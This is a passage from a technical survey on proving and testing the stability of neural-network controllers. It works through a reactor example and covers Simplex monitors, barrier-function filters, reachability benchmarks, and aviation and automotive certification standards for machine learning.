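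At least one tool settled ten of the 12 benchmarks, either by proving the property or by finding a violation, although for aircraft collision avoidance this required fixing the pilot's response in advance. Docking and the full cart-pole problem remain unsolved. In the docking task, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Simulations looked stable, but the reachable set that CORA computed grew uncontrollably, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear speed limit. There is also little margin for loose bounds, because at the corner of the starting set nearest the target, the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 when the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded on a version with half the range of starting speeds.

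The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps in ten seconds. CORA proved the requirement only for a starting box with each side cut to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume.

Progress over the past year was mostly in speed. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, report results for five tools on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. Four of the tools had also taken part that year, and their verdicts hardly changed. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. The networks are still small, with no more than a thousand neurons. Training the controller differently can save more time than using a faster tool. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard navigation controller and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

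The tools disagree about the single pendulum because they model the controller's timing differently. The other tools hold each command for 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, while immrax models the network as reacting continuously. The pendulum reaches its target range too late under that model. The results for attitude control are less clear, because the table for immrax lists a violation while the accompanying text describes a proof.

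### Running the real code on real hardware

Reachability tools work with equations, so engineers also test the actual code in three stages. In *software-in-the-loop* tests, the compiled controller code runs on an ordinary computer and controls a simulated plant. In *processor-in-the-loop* tests, the code runs on its target processor. *Hardware-in-the-loop* tests add the real electrical connections and often real sensors or actuators, while a simulator models the rest of the plant in real time.

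NASA engineers worked out a similar sequence around 2005 for flight controllers that learn. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues recommend using the simplest simulation as much as possible, because each step towards real hardware costs more. The simulations range from a linear model on a desktop computer to a simulator connected to the aircraft. They consider testing on the real flight computer particularly important because computers differ in their numerical routines and in how they handle exceptions such as the failed sensor above.

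Jacklin and colleagues also described two programs for choosing test cases. One tried every combination of selected parameter values. The other, RASCLE, followed the gradient towards conditions in which stability declined fastest, much like today's searches for counterexamples. They warned that testing can never show the absence of errors, and saw Lyapunov analysis as attractive but hard to apply to realistic aircraft.

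A test called "hardware-in-the-loop" may include no hardware except computers. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025) describes one that uses a PC and a Jetson Nano, a small computer board. The PC sends the networks, the plant's equations and test data to the board and collects the results. This checks whether the board computes commands quickly enough, but it can't reveal a slow valve because the setup has no physical sensors or actuators.

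Timing tests should cover the whole path from sensor to actuator. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, camera images travel over Wi-Fi to a computer that runs the network and sends commands back to a microcontroller, which regulates the wheels 100 times per second. The measurements cover all three stages while the network is driving, rather than under an artificial load. An engineer can compare the longest delay in such a test with the loop's delay margin.

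### Evidence for the reactor

Each proof about the reactor depends on something that only a test can confirm.

| Claim | Method | Assumption | Test of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command stays within ±0.5 | Clip after the last layer | The compiler preserves the clip | All 4,096 readings, plus invalid ones, on the target processor |
| The command is zero at 150 °C | One evaluation of the compiled network | The sensor's zero and the valve's normal setting are correct | Calibration at 150 °C |
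| From 130–170 °C, the deviation shrinks by 5% per step | Lyapunov proof with V = x² | The growth factor is at most 1.2 and the valve delivers its full effect | Identification experiments and a valve test at both limits |
| The reactor is within 0.1 °C of its set point after 140 s | Reachability over 14 steps | The same, with no disturbance | Timed recovery on the hardware test rig and, from safe temperatures, on the reactor |
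| The temperature stays within 130–170 °C and settles within 1.5 °C | Bound on the next deviation | Disturbances add at most 0.5 °C per step, and all errors fit the budget | Plant records that include start-up and changes of feedstock |
| Small deviations die out with one sample of delay | Roots of the delayed loop | Commands arrive at most 10 s late | Timing from thermometer to valve under full processor load |

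The third assumption is the hardest to test, because the most informative experiments are also the most dangerous.

### What reopens the proof

If any assumption in the table changes, engineers need to check the claims that depend on it again. New weights affect every claim, but engineers can first try the old Lyapunov function V with the new network. If the verifier accepts the pair, they don't need to search for another V.

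Some claims may still hold with a new valve. If its control action is limited to 0.45, the reactor still recovers from 170 °C, but the first step reduces the deviation by 2.5% instead of 5%. The permitted disturbance then uses up the whole error budget, leaving no allowance for error in the model or the network.

A new sampling rate changes the closed loop even if the network and the reactor stay the same. If the controller sent a command only every 40 seconds, small deviations would oscillate with growing amplitude. Sampling faster can cause problems too, as the pendulum result suggests. A new compiler or processor means comparing the outputs and checking the timing again, and possibly redoing the proof if the rounding changes.

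Engineers can automate most of these checks. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links each claim about a system to its evidence. Teams usually run formal verification separately, so a change to the system may not trigger a new proof, and the argument then cites outdated evidence. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to connect the two. Engineers write requirements in fixed sentence templates, and software turns them into formal statements, sends each one to a suitable model checker or theorem prover, and inserts the result into the assurance case. The update is automatic when only the system changes, but someone has to rewrite a changed requirement by hand.

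For a neural controller, the stored evidence should identify the exact weights, plant model, Lyapunov function V, thresholds and verifier version. Verification that takes seconds can run after every change, but a 58-hour run, like the planar quadrotor's, has to wait for a release. Until then, a quick search for counterexamples can catch many mistakes.

A controller that keeps learning in operation changes its weights after all these checks. Jacklin and colleagues point out that certified software must behave in service as it did in testing, but a learning controller may reach different weights from different starting conditions. Good performance can also make the learning worse, because commands barely change when the aircraft is flying steadily and the algorithm may then fit its model to sensor noise. Engineers can add small test commands to prevent this, but their effect is hard to verify.

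### Who signs off on what

Control engineers sign off on the plant model, the closed-loop certificate and the margins. Numerical analysts sign off on rounding, integration errors and the verifier's tolerances, and machine-learning engineers on the training data, the weights and the exported network. Safety engineers decide whether the claims cover the hazards and whether every assumption has a test to support it.

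Someone has to be responsible for the combined error, because small errors can pass all four reviews and still add up to more than the reactor can tolerate. Suppose the growth factor is 1.23, the valve is 5% too weak and the disturbance is at its permitted 0.05. The reactor could tolerate each alone, but together they use 0.06 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.135 of a budget of 0.1, and a reactor that starts at 170 °C runs away if the disturbance persists.

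Scaling is another common gap. With several of the competition's networks, the user has to subtract 10 or 20 from the output, or multiply it by 11, to get the plant's command. Suppose the reactor's network expects deviations in units of 10 °C but receives them in degrees. Its effective gain rises from 0.7 to 7, and the temperature oscillates by up to 4 °C around the set point. The machine-learning engineer's tests still pass because they use the network's own units, and the control engineer's proof is still correct, but only for a gain of 0.7. Attala and colleagues reduce this risk by including the scaling in the network's RoboChart definition, so that a proof about the component covers it.

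## System-level protection and experience on hardware

A proof that holds when a system enters service can fail a few years later, because a worn valve, a changed load or a drifting sensor can break one of its assumptions. The network keeps computing commands as before. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that evidence from design and testing can't guarantee that a system will meet only the situations its engineers foresaw. Engineers therefore add protection that works while the system runs.

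### A monitor and a proven backup

The standard arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller runs the plant. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on critical systems. In the *Neural Simplex Architecture* of Phan and colleagues, which *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) summarises, the high-performance controller is a neural network.

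With this arrangement, the proof covers only the backup and the switching rule, so engineers can make the network as large as they like and retrain it without repeating the proof. In the reactor, the clip formula could serve as the backup for a much larger network that is also trained to save coolant.

### When the monitor has to switch

With a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step, the clip formula can hold the reactor only within |x| ≤ 2, as the section on margins showed. The backup therefore has to take over before the deviation passes 2.

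Suppose the monitor reads the temperature but not the network's command. It then has to allow for the worst command, full heating, with the disturbance pushing the same way. The next deviation could be

1.2x + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2x + 0.6,

which reaches 2 when x is about 1.17. The monitor must therefore switch at about 161.7 °C, and the network controls the reactor in only 58% of the required temperature range.

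A monitor that checks the command before it reaches the valve can intervene much later. It lets the command through if 1.2x + u + 0.1 is at most 2, with a matching check on the cold side. At 168 °C, for example, it accepts any command of −0.26 or lower. A network that follows the clip formula never triggers this monitor, even at 170 °C, because it already applies full cooling at that temperature.

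If the handover to the backup takes effect one sample late, the monitor that reads only the temperature has to allow for two bad steps, and its threshold drops from 1.17 to 0.47. With a delay of two samples, no threshold is safe, because the worst commands could take the reactor from its set point to a deviation of 2.18 before the backup acts.

The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable again, which is a stricter condition than being back below the threshold. For example, the badly retrained network from the previous section lets deviations grow by 5% per step. If it regains control as soon as the deviation is below 1.17, the deviation climbs to 1.20, one step of the backup brings it down to 0.94, and the cycle repeats every minute. The reactor stays within its limits but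 never settles. Engineers can require the backup to bring the deviation below 0.1 first, and can lock the network out after a few handovers.

### Filters that change a single command

A *safety filter* leaves the network in charge and changes a command only when it would lead to trouble. The usual tool is a barrier function b, which is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it. Schoellig and colleagues give the discrete-time condition as

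b(x⁺) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. So b may fall towards zero, but never below it. At each step, the filter picks the command closest to the network's that satisfies this inequality. The calculation resembles the earlier projection that made V fall, but it usually leaves the network alone when the state is far from the limits.

For the reactor, take b = 2 − |x| and α(b) = 0.5b. On the hot side, with the worst disturbance, the condition becomes

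u ≤ 0.9 − 0.7x.

If the network outputs +0.3 at x = 1.5, the filter sends −0.15 to the valve. With α(b) = b, the filter would send +0.1, because the limit would be 1.9 − 1.2x, the same as for the monitor that checks commands. A smaller α makes the filter intervene further from the boundary.

A barrier function is valid only if every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies the condition. The function b = 2.4 − |x| fails this test because at x = 2.36 even full cooling can leave a deviation of 2.43, so the filter has no acceptable command. Engineers therefore have to prove the barrier condition over the whole set. Li and colleagues note that switching α,β-CROWN from a Lyapunov condition to another property usually means changing only a few lines of code.

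Barrier functions are hard to construct for nonlinear plants, and Schoellig and colleagues describe two alternatives. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set on a grid, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A *predictive safety filter* needs only a small region where a simple controller is proven safe. At each step, it looks for a sequence of commands that would take the plant from the next state to that region. If it finds one, it lets the network's command through.

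In the small loop without disturbances, suppose that region is the inner zone, |x| ≤ 0.714. A filter that plans seven steps ahead accepts any next state up to 2, while one that plans three steps ahead accepts only states up to 1.47. A filter with a longer plan therefore interferes less but needs more computation during operation. *Model-predictive shielding* is a simpler version that simulates one fixed backup controller instead of searching for commands.

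A filter that enforces a limit does not make the loop stable. With the badly retrained network and α(b) = b, the temperature climbs to 169 °C and stays there. The barrier condition holds at every step, so the filter never corrects the problem. Detecting it takes a second check, such as one that hands control to the backup when V has not fallen for a minute.

### Checking a neural certificate during operation

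Proving a barrier or Lyapunov condition in advance means covering the whole region, although any single run passes through very little of it. With 100 grid points per variable, a region with six variables has 10¹² points, but a path across it might need only about 100. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use this difference to check a neural barrier function while the system runs. At each step, their monitor works as follows:

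1. It computes a region containing every state the plant could reach within a chosen lookahead time. This takes a plant model and limits on the commands, but not the controller's weights.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where the barrier function is zero. There it checks the barrier condition on one linear piece of the ReLU network, then on neighbouring pieces within reach.
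4. If a check fails, it triggers the backup.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that the warning comes early enough if every check finishes within one observation interval and looks ahead by two intervals plus the time needed for a safe response. They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. The table shows 323 runs from random starting states.

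| Barrier network | Verification in advance | Runs with a warning, 4 s lookahead | Runs with a warning, 20 s lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | proved, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | proved, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 (of 306 with a listed outcome) |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | unsafe, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, within the 100 available. But the theorem holds only if every check meets the deadline, and an average doesn't show that. Checks also take longer near the boundary of the safe set, where more pieces of the network are within reach.

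A warning means that the certificate may fail at some state the satellite could reach, not that the satellite is about to leave the safe set. With the short lookahead, almost all runs passed even with a faulty certificate, because the faults were too far away to matter. The long lookahead covers many states that the satellite will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues add that a warning may come too late if the system is already close to the boundary.

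### Safety nets: correcting known errors

A safety net stores the correct outputs for the inputs that a network gets wrong. The system checks for a stored output before using the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, applies this method to aircraft collision avoidance.

The new generation of collision-avoidance systems looks up the best manoeuvre for each encounter in a precomputed table. Even a much reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but current avionics computers have a few hundred megabytes. Christensen and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents, and compared the networks' outputs with every table entry.

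| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every entry, however inaccurate the network is, because a less accurate network only makes the safety net larger. Overfitting, normally a fault in training, is useful here because the network never has to handle an input outside the table. On a desktop processor, each answer took less than 50 microseconds on average, and the aircraft needs one per second.

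When a situation falls between table entries, the system rounds it to the nearest entry, so the guarantee doesn't cover the advice for the exact situation. An earlier safety net by Damour and colleagues (2021) verified whole boxes of inputs instead of single points. The simplified systems are also far smaller than the real ones. For example, the system for turns assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

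The guarantee covers agreement with a table and does not establish that a feedback loop is stable. A safety net for the reactor would first need a proof that the reference controller is stable even with the rounding. If the table listed temperatures 1 °C apart, rounding would change the command by at most 0.035, and the reactor would settle within 0.7 °C if nothing else disturbed it.

### Needless handovers, transients and shared faults

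Every handover reduces performance, and operators may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. The US Air Force introduced an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 in 2014. It monitors a human pilot and limits its interventions by waiting until almost the last moment at which an automatic recovery would still clear the ground. In neural systems, the backup can help the network avoid handovers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reports that the Neural Simplex Architecture does this by passing limited information from the safe controller to the neural one.

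The handover can disturb the plant. Suppose the reactor's valve can change its output by only 0.1 per step, and the network is heating at full power when the backup takes over at 150 °C. The temperature still rises to 174 °C before it starts to fall, even without a disturbance. The monitor therefore has to treat the valve's position as part of the state. If the backup has memory, its sum of past errors may also be badly out of date. Engineers often reset this memory so that the backup's first command matches the network's last one. This avoids a jump, but in an emergency the reactor may need a jump to full cooling.

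Faults that affect the monitor and the controller together are more dangerous. If the thermometer sticks at 150 °C, the network, the monitor and the backup all receive a deviation of zero, and none of them cools the reactor as it runs away. A weak valve that delivers only 0.45 is just as dangerous, because the backup can then hold the reactor only up to a deviation of 1.75 when the disturbance is 0.1. A monitor designed for a limit of 2 could switch to the backup at 1.9, where recovery is no longer guaranteed.

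Duplicating a component helps against random breakdowns but not against a design error. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants the main concern is a software fault shared by every copy, and that the established defence is to build the copies differently. *Synergistic Simplex* makes a similar point about learned components, which tend to fail together, and recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. For the reactor, that could mean adding a second thermometer of another type, connected to a separate processor that runs the monitor.

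### What has run on hardware

**Aircraft.** In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System put a learning neural network on a modified F-15 to help the aircraft adapt to damage. The learning rule came with a Lyapunov argument that tracking errors stay bounded under assumptions about the aircraft, but this did not rule out oscillations. In one series of flights, the engineers simulated a stuck stabilator, the movable tail surface that controls pitch. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but that the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll when the pilot tried to correct its motion.

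AI agents now fly fighter aircraft in tests. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that they made 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights in April 2026, using data from an infrared sensor. In July, the US defence research agency DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16. A pilot on board can return to human control with a switch, and so acts as both monitor and backup. This protects only against faults that develop slowly enough for a person to notice and correct.

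These flights are evidence from testing. DARPA's announcement mentions no stability proof and doesn't say whether the agent is a neural network. According to the announcement, the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged, so the existing flight-control system presumably still stabilises the aircraft while the agent decides where to fly.

**Fusion experiments.** In 2022, Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural network to shape the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that confines it with magnetic fields. The plasma is unstable without control. The network was trained entirely in simulation, then set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times per second. It worked in experiments, but there was no proof of stability. Losing the plasma in a small research machine usually only ruins an experiment, but in a large reactor it could damage the walls.

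**Drones and legged robots.** In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues raced a drone controlled by a neural network against three human champions, and it won 15 of 25 races. Eight of its ten defeats involved a collision with a gate or with the opponent's drone. Rudin and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for a four-legged robot in about 20 minutes by simulating thousands of copies of the robot at once, then used it to walk the real robot over rough ground. Neither controller had a stability proof, though the racing quadrotor of Pries and Ryll had one under the strong assumptions described earlier.

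**Power systems.** Some of the strongest results are proofs about controllers that have not been used on a real grid. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2022) designed neural controllers that help keep a grid's frequency steady. Each controller's response always increases with the frequency error, and they proved that any weights that preserve this property make a simplified grid model stable. They tested the controllers in simulation on a standard model of the New England grid.

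**CERN.** *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) lists projects on beam steering, collimator alignment and cooling tower regulation. For a cooling tower, engineers trained a network to imitate a model-predictive controller and then verified selected properties of the network. For example, to check whether it can ever command a fan speed in a given range, they used a verifier to try to prove that it never does. A counterexample is an input that produces such a speed.

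These properties concern the network's output and do not show that the cooling loop is stable. Fink and colleagues consider Lyapunov and barrier functions attractive for tasks such as temperature control, but say that finding valid ones for large networks is an open research problem. In their experience, general-purpose software model checkers do not suit deep networks.

### The case for testing without a proof

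For many robots, testing has worked well enough that a proof may seem unnecessary. Engineers can train a controller on thousands of simulated robots with different masses, friction and delays, try it on hardware, and retrain it when it fails. A fall usually means repairing the robot, and it provides useful data. Hardware tests also include the real motors, gears and floor, whereas a proof relies on equations to represent them. Proofs are not yet feasible for most of these machines. Verification is already difficult with six state variables, and a walking robot has dozens, as well as feet that repeatedly strike the ground.

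Schoellig and colleagues, who use this approach, note that its performance on real systems depends strongly on how well the training data cover the conditions in service. Randomising the simulator makes up for part of the mismatch between the two, but it reduces performance by an amount that is hard to predict.

Rare failures are harder to rule out by testing. After N hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N per hour, if conditions stay the same. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 hours, they need 3,000 hours without a failure, which 40 robots can complete in about three days. To show less than one failure in 10 million hours, they need 30 million hours, or more than 3,400 years on one machine. The count starts again whenever the network's weights change. Simulation can supply the hours more easily, but its results apply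 only to the simulated plant. A simulator that uses the wrong growth factor for the reactor will fail to show the runaway at 170 °C, as will a proof with the same error.

So the choice depends mainly on how bad a failure would be. A proof adds little for a warehouse robot that can fall over safely, at least while proofs take as much work as they do now. Relying on tests alone seems hard to justify for the reactor, where even one runaway is unacceptable and tests near 170 °C are dangerous. The Simplex architecture is a compromise: engineers can test the network and prove only the backup. But the backup must be able to recover from any state the network leaves the plant in, and some plants have no such backup, such as a robot in the middle of a jump, which can't simply stop.

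## What aviation and other safety standards ask for

Before a new flight controller can enter service, its manufacturer has to convince an authority that it is safe. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Industry standards describe the evidence these authorities expect.

European and US rules for large aeroplanes already require fast pitching oscillations to die out quickly, whatever computes the commands, and manufacturers demonstrate this by analysis and flight tests. A neural controller therefore doesn't need a new stability requirement, but the usual way of checking software doesn't work when its behaviour comes from training.

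### Why requirements don't lead to weights

Engineers develop aircraft systems under ARP4754B, a standard from SAE International. They work out how bad each failure would be and assign a *development assurance level*, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). They then divide the system's requirements among individual pieces of software and hardware. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers the software.

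The levels exist because design errors have no failure rate like that of a valve, which may stick once in 100,000 hours. A wrong line of code is wrong from the start. The standards therefore require more thorough development and checking at higher levels, rather than a failure probability.

At levels A to C, DO-178C requires engineers to trace every software requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. If the reactor used the clip formula, engineers could trace the requirement to keep the command within ±0.5 to the line that clips it. A neural network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. Every requirement would trace to that same loop, which would be identical in a network that let the reactor run away. The behaviour depends on the weights, but no single weight keeps the temperature below 170 °C.

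Test coverage doesn't help either, for the reasons given in the section on unit evidence. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, make the same objection in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

A Lyapunov proof partly restores traceability by connecting a requirement to all the weights at once. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets formal proofs replace some tests if the method is sound and engineers justify every assumption. But a stability proof covers only one property, so it can't rule out other unwanted behaviour, which is one purpose of tracing code back to requirements.

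### The W-shaped process

EASA's answer is *learning assurance*, a planned series of steps for finding and correcting errors in the learning process. It must also show that the trained model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) arranges the steps in a W shape. The first V covers data and training, and the second covers the software that will run on the aircraft. The table shows where stability evidence for the reactor would fit.

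| Step | Stability evidence |
|---|---|
| System requirements and design | Temperature range, valve limit, sampling period and permitted disturbance |
| Requirements for the network | Permitted range of commands at each temperature |
| Data management | Training states up to the edges of the range |
| Learning process management | Choice of architecture, loss and form of V |
| Model training | Candidate controller and V, with the counterexamples found |
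| Learning process verification | Proof that V falls, using the trained weights |
| Model implementation | Bound on rounding errors in the compiled network |
| Inference model verification and integration | Repeated proof with the exported weights, and timing tests |
| Independent data and learning verification | Recheck of the certificate with a second program |
| Verification of the network's requirements | Proof that every command is within its permitted range |
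| Verification of the system's requirements | Closed-loop tests, including margins and disturbances |

EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, divides this process into a system level and an AI level. Stability belongs to the system level because it depends on the plant as well as the network. At the AI level, engineers can check only a requirement derived from stability, such as the reactor's permitted range of commands.

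The W-shaped process has a step for managing data, which represent the outside world for a network that recognises runways. It has no step for managing the plant model, whose equations serve that purpose in a Lyapunov proof. An applicant would have to add the model and its error bound to the evidence, and put them under the same version control as the weights.

### "Stability" can mean something else

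Aviation documents on machine learning often use "stability" for a property of the network alone. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) illustrates *local stability* with a check on all inputs within 5% of a given input X. The network passes if its output f(Z) stays between a lower limit l(X) and an upper limit u(X) for every such input Z. A verifier can prove this the same way it proves a decrease condition, by showing that the larger of f(Z) − u(X) and l(X) − f(Z) has an upper bound of at most zero.

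Passing this check does not make a control loop stable. At 155 °C, where x = 0.5, a 5% change in x changes the small controller's command by 0.0175, but changes the command of the badly retrained version, which has a gain of 0.15, by only 0.004. With a limit of 0.01, the working controller would fail the check and the retrained one, which lets the reactor run away, would pass.

EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* showed that formal methods can support several of EASA's objectives for machine learning, including stability and robustness. Its test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. According to Cofer (2023), the project verified the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity. All three properties concern how the estimator responds to its inputs, since it doesn't control anything. The project shows that EASA is open to proofs about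 networks, but it doesn't set a precedent for proofs about closed loops.

### What EASA proposes

EASA's concept papers are not binding, but EASA says the 2024 issue can serve as a basis for individual approvals until formal rules exist. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and asked for comments by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. On 5 December, EASA's consultation page still offered only the proposed version.

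mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the opening chapters. EASA sorts systems by how much authority people give them. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it can act while a person keeps the ability to override it, and at Level 3 it has full authority. A network that moves an elevator 100 times per second doesn't fit this scale neatly. The pilot may be able to switch it off, as at Level 2, but can't review individual commands.

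EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, because there are too many possible inputs, so it aims to limit the uncertainty and manage what remains. This is realistic for a system that processes camera images with millions of pixels. But a verifier can cover every state in a given region for a controller with two or three state variables. Such controllers could meet a higher standard of evidence than EASA's framework assumes.

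The main substitute for tracing is the *operational domain*, a description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers then show that the system behaves acceptably within it. They would probably define a controller's domain as a box, with a range for each state variable. A Lyapunov certificate usually covers only part of that box, so the applicant may have to declare a smaller domain. The domain also has to include conditions that aren't part of the state, such as the permitted load and disturbance.

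Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, for robustness, EASA's earlier concept papers include requests for tests on independent data and measurable bounds on how well a model generalises. A bound on average performance would not be enough for a control loop. In the first section's example, a trap captured only 0.2% of starting states, so the controller could still meet a target of 99% successful recoveries. In the same papers, EASA also asks applicants to show that converting the trained model into flight software doesn't degrade its behaviour. A proof that includes rounding errors would be direct evidence of that. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring whether to accept formal methods as evidence.

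Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning components contain no items at level A or B, the two most critical levels. Loss of primary flight control is normally catastrophic, so this rules out many of the controllers for which a stability proof would be most valuable. According to mefby, the proposed Issue 03 could reduce the required level by one for a system that makes operations demonstrably safer, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

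Binding rules are still some way off. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems may be and does not permit learning in service. Developers have to train new versions offline, introduce them through a controlled process and monitor their performance.

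This suits Lyapunov proofs, because a certificate applies to fixed weights. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal, to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

These rules may not mention closed-loop stability. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects on AI as requirements, data, robustness tests, monitoring and a link to the safety assessment. Closed-loop stability isn't on the list, so the applicant would have to include it through the safety assessment, by identifying an unstable loop as a hazard.

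### The joint standard and the FAA

Since 2019, SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a common standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It adds a layer between ARP4754B and DO-178C for the *machine learning constituent*, meaning the models and the processing of their inputs and outputs.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft of the standard. The first issue will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, up to level C. A first ballot in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in early December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December. An analysis of what is missing for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

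The restriction to supervised learning may exclude some neural controllers. A network that imitates a linear-quadratic regulator learns from correct answers, so it should qualify. A network trained jointly with a Lyapunov function V has no correct answers to learn from, only a penalty when V fails to decrease, so the first issue may not cover it. A proof about the final weights is valid however they were trained, but it covers only one property, so the authority still depends on a sound training process for everything else.

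Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a similar objection to the draft, which it thinks puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished product. In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six characteristics that applicants should address: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to input changes and completeness of the data. Closed-loop stability is not among them, but a certificate for specific weights seems well suited to what the FAA wants because it is evidence about the finished product.

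The FAA also prefers to learn from real applications before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap starts with fixed models in less critical functions. When existing methods don't fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on the evidence for that project in a document called an issue paper. In principle, a manufacturer can therefore propose a Lyapunov certificate without waiting for a new standard.

### Road vehicles and industrial plants

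Outside aviation, the standards leave more of the choice to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. An unstable neural steering loop would fall under ISO 21448. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI from the vehicle's hazards and argue from evidence that the AI meets them. A requirement for closed-loop stability would come from that hazard analysis.

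ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers AI and functional safety in general. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, the TS 22440 series. TR 5469 sorts AI by how well existing safety standards apply to the technology and by how the system uses it. One category covers AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect how often that function has to act. A reactor controlled by a large network, with a separate, proven backup, could fall into this category. Most of the safety argument would then concern the backup, and stability of the network's own loop would mainly reduce the number of handovers.

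### Using a certificate in a safety case

A *safety case* is an assurance case about safety. Suppose its main claim is that the reactor never leaves the range from 130 to 170 °C if it starts there. The argument has two parts:

1. No step leads out of the range as long as the errors in the model, valve and network, together with the disturbance, stay within the budget from the section on unit evidence.
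2. The real reactor stays within that budget.

The first part is mathematical, and the certificate is the evidence for it. The second part is a claim about the physical world, supported by the tests listed in the section on unit evidence. An assessor will probably spend more time on the second part, because a correct certificate doesn't make its assumptions any more likely to be true.

For assumptions that can fail at random, engineers can put a number on the risk. If the first part is correct, then

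P(leaving the range) ≤ the sum of P(assumption i fails).

This holds even if the failures are related. Suppose the valve becomes too weak at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the thermometer drifts too far at 10⁻⁶, and a command arrives too late at 10⁻⁷. The sum is 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. For comparison, the usual target for a catastrophic failure in a large aeroplane is below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The valve accounts for 90% of the sum, so a better Lyapunov function would reduce it substantially only if it tolerated a weaker valve. A wrong growth factor has no hourly rate, so the engineer has to argue separately that the experiments would have revealed it.

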